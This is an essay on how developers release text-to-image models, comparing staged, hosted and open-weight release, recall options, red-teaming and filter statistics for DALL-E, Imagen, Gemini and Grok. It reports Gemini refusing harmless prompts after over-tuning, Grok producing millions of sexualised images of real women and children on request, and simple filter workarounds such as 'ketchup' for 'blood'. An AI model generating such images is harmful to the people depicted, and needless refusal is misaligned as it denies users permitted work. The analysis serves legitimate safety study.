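# Staged release and open release of text-to-image models: the power to recall against public stress testing

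## What it means to release a text-to-image model

A text-to-image model is a computer program that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. A developer builds one by training a neural network on a very large collection of pictures paired with captions, usually gathered from the web. Training produces a set of weights, the learned numbers that determine which picture the model makes for a given prompt. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The first modern system, from 2015, produced blurry pictures 32 pixels across. By 2022 the best systems produced pictures that looked almost like photographs.

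Several text-to-image models appeared within months of each other in 2022, and their developers had to decide who could use them and how. Google published papers and sample pictures for Imagen and Parti but did not release the models. OpenAI ran DALL-E 2 on its own servers and gradually gave more people access. Stability AI, a start-up, put the weights of Stable Diffusion online for anyone to download.

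Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh (2023) treat the choice of how to release a model as a trade-off. Their paper, *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, is a literature review that sorts the dangers of these models into 22 types, and it discusses release in a short passage on "operational solutions". In limited release, the developer publishes results or a demonstration but keeps the model. In staged release, which they call "staggered", the developer widens access step by step. Both leave the developer some control, and potentially the power to recall the model (withdraw it, pause it or restrict what it will do) if people misuse it or it has unintended effects. Open sourcing instead lets large numbers of people stress test the model, which can expose vulnerabilities and biases, making improvement possible and increasing transparency. They add that such testing has to avoid perpetuating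 the exploitation of workers.

The passage is a few sentences long and gives no evidence for either benefit. It gives no example of a developer recalling a model, or of one fixing a flaw that the public found. For stress testing it cites *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022), which makes a narrower point. The paper recommends testing "with an adversarial mindset" by a culturally diverse pool of people, who will probably notice a wider range of problems. It does not discuss open sourcing. All three researchers worked at Google, and they made their example pictures with Parti, which Google had kept in-house. A developer could follow their advice with a good red team, a group chosen to look for flaws, without releasing the model.

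Bird and colleagues also concede that neither strategy does much if the underlying data and model stay biased, and that neither touches the jobs that illustrators may lose. What release decisions can plausibly affect is a shorter list of harms:

- Users make sexual images of real people without their consent, and of children. A BBC investigation cited in the review found people trading AI-generated images of child sexual abuse online.
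- Users make pictures to deceive, for instance as false evidence in propaganda or as bait in a scam.
- Models produce stereotypes that nobody asked for. In research by Bianchi and colleagues, Stable Diffusion depicted software developers exclusively as men.
- Models sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly, which can breach someone's privacy or copyright.

Recall bears mainly on sexual and deceptive images, because the person making them needs continued access to a model. Testing bears mainly on stereotypes and copying, which turn up in innocent use and which a developer can repair only after somebody has noticed them. (The division is rough. A model can also sexualise people in response to a harmless prompt.)

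### The parts of the system, and who receives them

A text-to-image model is several programs working together. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning, and an image generator turns those numbers into a picture. In the common design, called diffusion, the generator starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the encoded prompt. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the picture and then use a decoder to expand the result to full size.

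The developer usually adds safety filters around these two parts. These are separate checks that block a prompt or a finished picture if it seems to break the rules. Setting the rules means judging what counts as unsafe. Solaiman (2023) notes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that Stable Diffusion's filter mostly stopped sexually explicit pictures and let violence and gore through. The last part is the interface, which may be a website, a chat bot or a programming interface (which lets other people's software send prompts and collect pictures).

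Under a limited release, outsiders receive none of this, only a paper and samples the developer picked. Under hosted access, they get the interface, while everything else runs on the developer's servers, including the filters, so users cannot remove them. An open-weight release gives users the text encoder and the generator. The accompanying code may include the filter, but it runs on the user's own machine, and as Solaiman points out, the user can weaken it or switch it off. The user can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new pictures to change what it can produce. "Open source" in the strict sense also requires releasing the code and information about the training data. Much of what people call open sourcing in this field, including the release of Stable Diffusion, is open-weight release.

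These differences determine what kind of testing is possible. Someone who has only the interface can do black-box testing, which means trying inputs and looking at outputs. If a hosted system refuses a prompt, that tester often cannot tell whether the generator is unable to make the picture or a filter blocked it. In white-box testing, the tester has the weights and can remove the filter to examine the generator directly.

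### Six levels of access

Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, places releases on a gradient from fully closed to fully open. The gradient covers generative AI in general, so some of its examples are language models. Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends mostly on where its weights are stored.

| Level | Who can use it | Who can inspect it | Can the developer change or withdraw it? |
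|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed (Imagen) | The developer's staff | The staff; outsiders see chosen samples | Yes |
| Staged (GPT-2) | A group that grows over time | Partners first, then others, as far as each stage allows | Only what it has not yet handed over |
| Hosted (Midjourney; DALL-E 2 at first) | People the developer admits to its website or bot | Outsiders, by black-box testing | Yes, for all users at once |
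| Programming interface (DALL-E 2, seven months later) | Admitted programmers and their customers | Outsiders, by black-box testing in bulk; some services also allow fine-tuning | Yes; it can also cap requests or block one account |
| Downloadable (Stable Diffusion) | Anyone with the files and the hardware | Anyone with the files, by white-box testing; training data may be missing | Not the copies people already have |
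| Fully open (BLOOM and GPT-J, language models) | Anyone with the files and the hardware | Anyone, including the training data and code | Not the copies people already have |

Staging describes when outsiders get access, while the other five levels describe how much access they get, so the six don't quite form a single scale. Bird and colleagues classify DALL-E 2 as a staggered release and Solaiman uses it as an example of hosted access, and both are right. Developers can also gate a release, which means choosing who gets access. They can gate a website, a programming interface or a download, but gating works badly for downloads because researchers share files with one another and the developer cannot reliably detect it.

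The table also shows that a hosted model can undergo public stress testing, meaning probing by large numbers of outsiders whom the developer did not choose, while the developer keeps the power to recall it. Solaiman's example of large-scale probing is Galactica, a language model that Meta released with an online demonstration. Members of the public pointed out risks such as the generation of disinformation, and Meta took the demonstration down within three days. This is only one case, and it involves a text model, but it shows that the two benefits can occur together. A downloadable model allows deeper testing, including white-box tests, fine-tuning, and experiments that the developer's rules would forbid.

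### The precedent of GPT-2

The term "staged release" comes from the release of GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full model for fear of malicious uses. Instead, it published a version with 124 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), about 8% of the full model's size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

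The schedule was less orderly than it looks in hindsight. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI only started using the term "staged release" in May, when it revised its earlier decision to withhold the model.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains why OpenAI released the smaller versions of its language model first. Larger versions tend to write coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI worried more about people using them for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse. Starting with the small versions gave its staff time to study the risks and use the findings to guide the release of the next size up. It also gave other researchers time to work on defences, and the public time to grow more sceptical of what it read.

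During the nine months, OpenAI gave four academic partners early access to study questions such as whether readers fall for machine-written disinformation and how extremists might use the model. According to the summary of its standard agreement, partners had to report every four weeks and submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI's staff also watched online forums where they expected abusers to gather. They saw some discussion of misuse but almost no sign of anyone carrying it out.

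It is hard to say how much the delay achieved. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, and nobody can know what would have happened if OpenAI had published the full model in February 2019. Meanwhile, students at two universities independently replicated GPT-2, and one group published its version before OpenAI had published its largest. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that by then secrecy could no longer stop a motivated imitator.

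OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, but it could not recall any of them because each was a public download. It could only choose not to release the next one. With DALL-E 2, each stage gave more people access to a model on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI could withdraw that access. Bird and colleagues connect staggered release with recall, and that connection holds when the model is hosted, as DALL-E 2 was. Staging that ends in published weights gives the developer more time before full release, but the developer cannot recall the weights once they are published.

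### Available is not the same as usable

Classifying releases by what the developer hands over still leaves out whether people can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates availability from access and divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and the skill required) and utility (such as the languages a model handles and the quality of its documentation).

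Their clearest example comes from language models. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to download, but very few people could test the model on their own hardware. Even at reduced precision, it needed at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers. GPT-4's weights were secret, but a person with no technical training could put questions to it in a browser, so it was more open to mass testing.

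Misuse also depends a good deal on who builds an easy interface, because weights alone are of little use to someone who cannot set up the software. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of deepfake apps built around image generators, which people have used to make sexual images without consent. Both the users and the victims have included minors. The developer of a hosted model can cut off a customer who builds such an app. The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor what happens on other people's machines, although a hosting platform can make new copies harder to find by taking the weights down.

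Hosted access also creates usability problems for testers. Bird and colleagues note that commercial image models often exclude whole territories and work best for people fluent in the language of the training data, which narrows the culturally diverse pool of testers that Hutchinson and colleagues had in mind. The control that lets a developer repair or recall a hosted model also lets the developer change it without notice. A tester who finds a bias through a website may come back a week later to a different model, unable to tell whether the developer fixed the problem, hid it behind a filter or changed something else. A tester who has downloaded the model can repeat the test next year on exactly the same weights.

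## Keeping a model back and letting users in by stages

Staff at Google and OpenAI had documented much the same concerns about stereotypes and deception before the public used Imagen, Parti or DALL-E 2. Google kept Imagen and Parti in-house, while OpenAI gave a few hundred people access to DALL-E 2 at first and more than three million by November 2022. Comparing the three models therefore gives some idea of what a developer gains from releasing a model in stages.

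### Why Google withheld Imagen and Parti

Saharia, Chan and colleagues introduced Imagen in May 2022 in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*. In the paper's last section, they explained why they would keep the model inside Google and release neither the code nor a public demonstration. One reason was that people could misuse such a model to harass others or spread misinformation.

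Another reason was the training data. The team had trained Imagen on about 860 million captioned pictures, roughly 400 million of them from LAION-400M, a public collection gathered from the web. Researchers who audited LAION-400M had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Saharia and colleagues wrote that this finding informed their judgement that Imagen was not suitable for public use "at this time". The audit was possible because LAION-400M had been published, so outside scrutiny of an open dataset helped persuade the company to withhold Imagen.

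In small tests of their own, Saharia and colleagues also found that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and that it matched professions to Western gender stereotypes. They called these findings preliminary and left a full analysis to future work. Imagen's pictures also looked less realistic when they included people. Raters saw an Imagen picture next to a real photograph with the same caption and chose the one that looked more real, so a perfect imitation would be chosen half the time. They chose Imagen's picture about 39% of the time, and about 44% once the team removed captions that mentioned people.

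Parti followed in June. It builds a picture piece by piece, much as a translation program builds a sentence word by word, and its largest version had 20 billion parameters. On the project's website, Google Research acknowledged that Parti produced stereotyped pictures of lawyers, flight attendants and homemakers, and that its pictures of weddings looked Western. The team also worried about deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures of real people. It decided not to release the models, code or data "without further safeguards in place" and planned to work on filters for prompts and finished pictures.

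Both teams published test prompts in place of the models. DrawBench, from the Imagen team, has 200 prompts in 11 categories, including colours, counting, object positions and misspelled words. PartiPrompts has more than 1,600. Any developer can run these through its own model and ask people to judge the results. This is useful, but the prompts mostly test whether a picture matches its description. They did not help anyone find out whether a model would make a sexual picture of a real person.

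Saharia and colleagues took some of DrawBench's prompts from people who had been trying out OpenAI's models, drawing on Reddit and a short study of DALL-E 2 by Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson. They also had raters compare Imagen with DALL-E 2 side by side. Google could make that comparison because OpenAI had let outsiders use DALL-E 2, but OpenAI had no way to do the same with Imagen.

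Yu, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, wrote that they could not release Parti, so they described how they had arrived at their sample pictures. They tried a prompt, looked at the results, then reworded the prompt and tried again until they got a good picture. They also reported failures, such as Parti drawing bananas when they asked for a plate with no bananas on it.

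Google's researchers had concerns about pictures of people, so they often used animals as the main characters instead. The sample pictures at the front of the Imagen paper include a dog on a bicycle and teddy bears swimming, but no people. Readers of either paper had little chance to check how the models depicted people, which was one of Google's main worries.

Saharia and colleagues promised to look for a middle way between outside auditing and unrestricted access. In practice, Google chose limited hosted access. In November 2022 it put Imagen into an app called AI Test Kitchen, where users could design a city or dress a cartoon monster, but only by filling in a few words of a ready-made prompt. Google offered Imagen to some of its cloud customers in 2023 and put a later version on a public website in 2024. It has since discontinued Imagen. The app gave Google very tight control, but users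 who could change only a few words of a prompt would not find many of the model's flaws.

### The outside red team for DALL-E 2

OpenAI began by inviting 23 outside researchers in February 2022 to look for flaws in DALL-E 2, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). One of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users, and OpenAI followed it.

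WIRED reported in May 2022 that, in the red team's tests, all eight prompts about a man in prison or an angry man produced pictures of men of colour. If DALL-E 2 had been equally likely to draw a white man or a man of colour each time, this would happen in about one in 256 sets of eight prompts. The sample is tiny, though, and red teams choose the prompts most likely to cause problems. The result is good evidence that the model had learned to associate men of colour with prison and anger, but it gives little indication of how often an ordinary user would see this.

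Several members of the red team advised OpenAI to release the model without the ability to make faces. OpenAI kept that ability and asked early users not to share realistic faces. The request limited how many people would see a harmful picture, but it left the association in the model.

The red team also could not see the training data, so it could show that a prompt produced a stereotype but could not trace the stereotype to particular pictures or captions. The auditors of LAION-400M, by contrast, could examine that dataset directly.

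WIRED also reported the charge that the exercise served to protect the company. The charge has some merit, because OpenAI took the advice to start slowly, a fairly small concession, but did not take the advice that would have removed a major feature. But OpenAI also published examples of the model's gender and racial bias in its own document on risks, which a company that wanted only to protect itself had no need to do. The red team probably influenced the release, but it had no power to stop it, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell how the company had weighed its advice.

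### From 400 users to three million

After the red team, OpenAI widened access in five steps.

| Date in 2022 | Who could use DALL-E 2 | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 400 people, half of them OpenAI's staff | No commercial use; no sharing of realistic faces |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more each week from a waitlist | Still no sharing of realistic faces |
| 20 July | One million more, invited over several weeks | Commercial use allowed; no violent, adult or political pictures; no likenesses of public figures |
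| 28 September | Anyone who signed up | Filters against sexual, violent and other forbidden pictures |
| 3 November | Programmers, who could build it into their own products | OpenAI's filters built in |

Sources differ on the dates and the size of the first group. The timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) puts the April, May and July steps a month too early. An archived copy of the same post has the later months, which match the dated announcements, so someone probably introduced the error when updating the website. The Verge's *OpenAI's image generator DALL-E is available for anyone to use immediately* dates the end of the waitlist to 28 September.

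Vox and WIRED reported that the first group had about 400 users, while OpenAI's timeline lists 200 "artists, researchers, and trusted users". Both numbers can be right. Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* broke down the limit of 400 into 200 employees, ten creatives, 165 "company friends" and a few researchers, so the timeline's 200 are most likely the people who did not work at OpenAI.

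If so, more than four in five of the outsiders were company friends, a category that covered OpenAI's board members, some Microsoft employees, and friends and relatives of staff. This pool was hardly as culturally diverse as Hutchinson and colleagues had recommended. OpenAI acknowledged that selective access could favour certain groups but thought it was the right approach overall at the start. It limited access to 400 people so that its staff could review the images and study potential misuse.

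By 18 May, users had made more than three million pictures. Jang (2022) wrote in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI had improved its prompt filters and adjusted its system for detecting violations. When reviewers confirmed that a picture broke the rules, OpenAI deactivated the user's account. It planned to admit users faster as it grew more confident in these measures.

OpenAI described a longer list of changes in July. According to its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the company now rejected uploaded pictures with realistic faces, as well as attempts to depict celebrities and prominent politicians. It had made its filters more accurate, and early users' reports of biased pictures had helped it design a change to make the people in DALL-E 2's pictures more varied. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) added that the company had used further techniques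 to stop the model producing realistic faces of real people.

The ban on political pictures covered ballot boxes and protests (Michigan Public, 2022), so it also ruled out a good deal of ordinary political expression.

Most of these changes were to the system around the model, where OpenAI could add a filter or adjust a prompt within weeks. Problems that came from the training data took longer to fix. OpenAI had removed sexual pictures from the data to prevent harm to women, and Vox reported that DALL-E 2 then made fewer pictures of women in general. OpenAI changed that filtering for DALL-E 3, which came out in October 2023. Staged access to a finished model gives a developer time to find such problems, but fixing them usually requires training another model.

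The steps were also very uneven. At the rate announced in May, about 9,000 people would have joined by 20 July. Even if OpenAI admitted several times that number, inviting a million people was a huge jump. The permitted uses changed too. OpenAI did not allow commercial use of the pictures during the preview, but from July people could sell them and could pay $15 for about 460 more. From the first few thousand users, OpenAI could learn about the flaws that careful, invited people ran into, but much less about strangers with a commercial motive.

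By the end of September, more than 1.5 million people were making over two million pictures a day. OpenAI said it dropped the waitlist because of what it had learned from real use, and again cited stronger filters and new ways of detecting misuse.

In November, OpenAI opened the programming interface. *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported more than three million users and four million pictures a day. Microsoft was building DALL-E into its Bing search engine, and other companies were using it to design clothes or decorate walls. OpenAI's filters for gore and hate symbols applied to these products too. But someone using another company's app might have no OpenAI account, so OpenAI could no longer block every user directly by deactivating accounts.

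Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that "there's a lot you can't predict". Vox's reporter objected that researchers already knew about many of the problems. The objection is strong for stereotypes, because the red team had found them before the preview began and OpenAI had published examples. It is weaker for misuse, where OpenAI had more to learn from real users. Filters have to handle the prompts people actually write, and a developer's staff can only guess at those beforehand. Brundage also said that some researchers at OpenAI were keen to release DALL-E 2 because others were catching up, so caution was not the only consideration.

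### The one published figure on misuse

OpenAI gave one figure for how often early users broke the rules. Jang reported in May that the company had flagged less than 0.05% of the pictures that users downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of these as violations. Multiplying the two gives the rate of confirmed violations:

0.0005 × 0.30 = 0.00015

That is fewer than about 15 in every 100,000 pictures downloaded or shared. It also means about seven in ten flags were false alarms, so OpenAI needed people to check them.

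OpenAI's 0.05% figure covers only pictures that somebody downloaded or shared, and OpenAI did not say how many there were. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant* applied it to all three million pictures, took 30% of the result, and concluded that 450 pictures had broken the rules. That number is at most a rough ceiling on the confirmed violations among the downloaded or shared pictures, and it does not show how many forbidden pictures DALL-E 2 made.

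The count of flagged pictures leaves out any abusive picture that a user made and looked at but left on the website, and any that OpenAI's system failed to flag. OpenAI did not publish the share of bad pictures that its system caught, so a low count could mean that users behaved well or that the system missed a lot.

The 0.05% figure also leaves out harms that the policy did not name. If a user asked for a flight attendant and got four women, nobody had broken a rule, so such stereotypes would not raise the figure however often the model produced them. The red team's most serious findings were of this kind.

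The users were also unusual, since most were staff, friends of the company or people it had selected. OpenAI had asked them not to share realistic faces, which removed many of the pictures most likely to deceive or humiliate somebody. The low rate is reassuring about this group under these rules, and it was a reasonable basis for admitting another thousand people, but it was weak evidence of what a million strangers would do.

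Even a very low rate of flagged pictures creates a lot of review work at scale. If users had saved all of the two million pictures they made each day in September, and the rates from May still held, OpenAI would have had up to 1,000 flagged pictures to review each day, about 300 of them real violations. The true numbers could have been lower, since people discard many pictures, or much higher if the new users were less careful. OpenAI had first limited access to 400 people so that its staff could look through what they made. With 1.5 million users, it had to rely on automatic detection for most of that work.

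### DALL-E 3 and later launches

OpenAI used early access again in 2023 and published much more about what it learned. Before releasing DALL-E 3, it gave an early version to a small number of testers in ChatGPT and some trusted users on Discord. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes an analysis of more than 100,000 requests from this alpha trial. About 3,500 pictures, or just under 2.6%, contained public figures.

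Some of those public figures appeared even though the user had not named them, and a filter that looks for names in prompts cannot catch that. OpenAI blocked more names and had ChatGPT refuse more requests. It also added a check on the finished picture, which could remove a public figure regardless of the prompt.

The red team for DALL-E 3 had already noticed the same problem. The alpha let OpenAI estimate how common it was, using prompts that people had written for their own purposes. A red team's success rate can't provide that estimate because the team picks its prompts to cause trouble. During the alpha, OpenAI also found cases it had not handled well, such as nudity in medical pictures, and confirmed that the people in DALL-E 3's pictures were mostly white, young and female. In response to this bias, OpenAI had ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people to prompts.

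The alpha also gave OpenAI a way to measure its filter for sexual pictures. OpenAI had at first labelled the filter's training pictures according to their prompts, but unsafe prompts often gave safe pictures, so many labels were wrong. OpenAI corrected them using a Microsoft service that classifies the picture itself. The filter also missed pictures in which only a small area was sexual, so OpenAI pasted pieces of sexual pictures into harmless ones and trained the filter on the results. It pasted harmless pieces into other pictures as well, so that the filter would not simply learn to detect pasting. It also ran the filter on three overlapping parts of each picture instead of only the centre.

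On the alpha test set, the share of sexual pictures that the filter caught rose from 73.5% to 93.9%. Of 64 especially hard pictures, it caught 50, up from one. On another test set, the share of harmless pictures that it wrongly flagged fell from 22.3% to 10.4%. This is the best evidence from any of these releases that early access can help a developer improve safeguards before a wide launch. However, much of the improvement came from better labels and training methods that OpenAI could have developed without outside users.

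More recent launches have moved faster than that of DALL-E 2, which was available only by invitation for months before it opened to everyone. In March 2025 OpenAI gave paying subscribers image generation with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Free users got it about a week later and programmers in April. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed the wait for free users to unexpectedly high demand. In August 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in its Gemini app and to programmers on the same day.

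OpenAI continued testing before launch with GPT-4o's image generation, taking some of the test prompts from outside red-teamers (OpenAI, 2025). It also set stricter limits for users it believed to be under 18 and barred children under 13. These age limits have no planned end, whereas the limits on DALL-E 2's users were meant to loosen as OpenAI learned more.

In April 2022 OpenAI limited the risk mainly by choosing who could send a prompt, but it now relies on several layers of filters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes one check on the written request before the model starts, another on any picture the user uploads, and a third on the finished picture before the user sees it. With a fast launch, a flaw that the filters miss can reach millions of people in the first few days, and the company has to repair or restrict a model already in use.

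## What a developer can withdraw from a hosted model

Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can change what users get long after launch. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out a scheme for such changes, written for the most capable AI models of every kind but well suited to image models. Under this scheme, a company prepares in advance, monitors the model and analyses what it finds, makes the correction, and then works on recovery and follow-up.

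Shutting the model down is the most drastic correction. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists milder ones: restricting certain users, capping how often people can send requests, and limiting features or permitted uses. It also recommends continuous logging and thresholds for action, so that a company does not have to decide during a crisis what is serious enough to act on.

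Recall of a text-to-image model can take six main forms. The speeds below are rough and measured from when the developer decides to act.

| Form of recall | Usual trigger | Speed | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter filter | Users find a way to make forbidden pictures | Hours to weeks | Pictures already shared; users can also reword their prompts |
| Closed account | One person breaks the rules, often repeatedly | Minutes | Pictures that person saved; the person can try another account or service |
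| Disabled feature | One ability causes most of the trouble | Hours to days | Pictures already shared; other products may keep the same ability |
| Return to an older version | An update introduces a fault | Hours, if the old version is still available | Pictures made since the update; flaws that the old version also had |
| Pause | The harm is serious, or nobody yet understands the cause | Hours to days | Pictures already shared; the flaw remains until someone repairs it |
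| Retirement | A newer model takes over | Usually months, with notice | Pictures already shared |

None of these withdrawals removes pictures that people have already saved. A developer that also owns the website where people post the pictures can delete the posts, but not copies on other sites or on people's phones.

Returning to an older version is common in software, but there is no well-known case of a developer doing it with an image model for safety reasons. A rollback would help if an update had broken a filter, but not if every version had learned the same stereotype from similar training data.

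### Filters and closed accounts

Tightening a filter is the mildest form of recall, and it is easy to overdo. Microsoft reportedly tightened the filters within days of adding DALL-E 3 to Bing in 2023, until they blocked pictures from some of Bing's own suggested prompts. Keyword filters are also easy to get around. DALL-E 2's filter blocked "blood" but allowed "ketchup" and "red liquid", which can produce much the same picture. Checking the finished picture as well as the prompt helps, as it does with public figures in DALL-E 3.

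OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives enough figures to work out how much gets through when a developer does both. OpenAI ran the model on prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. An automated grader assessed the results by the consensus of ten judgements, and OpenAI counted how many of the violating pictures its filters would have stopped.

In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 pictures broke the rules. The check on the written request would have caught 529 of them and the checks on pictures 598. Together they would have caught 658, which left 27 that a user would have seen. If v is the share of generated pictures that break the rules and c is the share of those that the filters catch, then

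unsafe share = v(1 − c)

With v at 22.0% and c at 96.1%, the unsafe share is 0.87%, calculated from the unrounded counts.

ChatGPT Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, which reasons about a request before making a picture. OpenAI trained it to turn forbidden requests into acceptable pictures, so only 6.7% of its pictures broke the rules. The filters caught 87.5% of those, a smaller share than in standard mode, leaving 0.84% of all pictures unsafe. Judged by the catch rate alone, thinking mode would look about three times worse than standard mode, but a user who sends these prompts is about equally likely to get an unsafe picture from either.

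An unsafe share of 0.87% means about one success in 115 attempts. That is a low rate for someone who tries once, but a persistent user can try many times. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0087)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.58, or 58%.

Real attempts are not independent, so the chance of success is probably lower for someone who keeps sending the same blocked prompt and may be much higher for someone who learns from each refusal. But the calculation shows why a developer needs to watch accounts as well as pictures. At the rates in OpenAI's test, the filters would stop about 21 violating pictures in those 100 attempts, which would make the user easy to spot. If OpenAI closed the account after ten attempts, the chance of success would fall to about 8%. The user could open another account, but would have to start again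 each time.

OpenAI deactivated the accounts of DALL-E 2 users who broke its rules. The card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes wider monitoring and enforcement, but it mentions suspending accounts only for biological misuse, a new risk for an image model. A bioweapons expert judged that a few of the model's pictures, such as infographics, were accurate enough that they might help a novice do something dangerous. OpenAI responded by applying an extra rule to all of the model's inputs and outputs, which protected against misuse by every user because the model is hosted.

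OpenAI tested the next version on another set of prompts. *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that the new model's two variants showed unsafe pictures in 1.09% and 1.41% of cases, against 1.64% for Images 2.0, but the differences were not statistically significant. The figure for Images 2.0 was almost twice what OpenAI had reported in April. OpenAI did not explain the increase, which could be due to harder prompts or stricter grading. These percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models on the same test than for judging how safe any one model is.

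The results for sexual prompts show how much OpenAI relies on its filters. With the more detailed of the two variants, the filters blocked 89.1% of these prompts or the resulting pictures, and only 10.4% of the prompts produced a safe picture.

These rates do not carry over to ordinary use, but OpenAI's image models produce more than three billion pictures a week, according to a company figure reported by The Next Web. At that volume, even one unsafe picture in a million would mean about 3,000 a week. Security researchers have also found a way to make recent OpenAI and Google image models produce nude pictures despite their safeguards, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026).

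### Google's pause of pictures of people

When a filter cannot fix a problem quickly, a developer can switch off the feature that causes it. Google did this with its Gemini chatbot in February 2024, about three weeks after adding an image generator based on the Imagen 2 model. Users had found that Gemini made historically inaccurate pictures, showing people of various ethnicities where the history called for white people. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, the pictures went viral, and Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people the same week, on 22 February.

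Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the cause the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone asking for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning did not allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Over time, the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

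The fault arose because Google overcorrected for the stereotypes that earlier image models had produced. Google's own tests either missed the fault or did not prevent the launch, and the public found it within weeks. As with Galactica, the developer withdrew part of the service within days of the public exposing a flaw.

The pause applied only to pictures of people. Gemini could still make other pictures, and Raghavan stressed that the app was separate from Google's search engine and its other products. But the pause blocked every picture of a person for all users, including the great majority that nobody would have objected to.

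Switching the feature off was much quicker than repairing it. Michigan Public reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff the company would improve its launch process and do more red-teaming. Google began restoring pictures of people in late August 2024, about six months after the pause, starting with paying subscribers. A pause stops new harm while the developer works on a repair.

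### Grok and the cost of waiting

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's public account there to edit photographs of real women and children so that they appeared undressed or in bikinis. The account posted the results publicly, often where the person pictured could see them.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, traced the surge to 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. From then to 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million pictures, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

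There are two main estimates of how many were sexualised. Conger and colleagues used AI models to classify 525,000 of the pictures and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of all posts, about 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 pictures from an 11-day period. It classed about 65% as sexualised, which implies about three million in total. Its estimate is higher partly because it included men and children and counted people in swimwear.

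The group also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives a total of 4.6 million pictures for the period, from which the group estimated 23,000 such images of children. Because the sample contained so few, chance alone puts the likely range at about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither estimate shows how many of the adults were real people who had not consented. Conger and colleagues compared the scale with that of Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

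X responded in steps:

- On 8 January it limited Grok's image creation to paying users. Fortune (2026) noted that paying users had card details on file, which in theory made them easier to identify. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Fortune that people could easily give false details or use temporary payment methods.
- On 14 January it restricted the feature further. It stopped everyone from using Grok's account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes a worldwide block on altering photographs in this way, and a block on generating such pictures from scratch only where they were illegal.

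According to Conger and colleagues, the paywall sharply reduced the number of pictures. But The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that users who did not pay could still edit pictures and digitally undress people. The more direct restriction came two weeks after the surge began.

On the lower estimate, Grok posted an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day between 31 December and 8 January. If X had introduced its paywall on 3 January, it could have prevented up to a million of them, assuming they were posted at an even rate. X could delete images from its own site afterwards, but not the copies that people had saved. It told TechSpot that it removed illegal content and permanently suspended accounts.

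#### Whether the restriction held

After the restriction, Grok's public account mostly ignored requests for bikinis, although it still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. But X had restricted only one way to reach the model. Conger and colleagues found that users could still make sexual pictures in private through Grok's app and website.

Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They described situations of real abuse and, in many cases, told Grok that the person in the photograph did not consent. According to Malwarebytes, Grok made sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts and, five days later, for 29 of 43. The fall from 82% to 67% could be chance with so few prompts. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, so better safeguards were possible.

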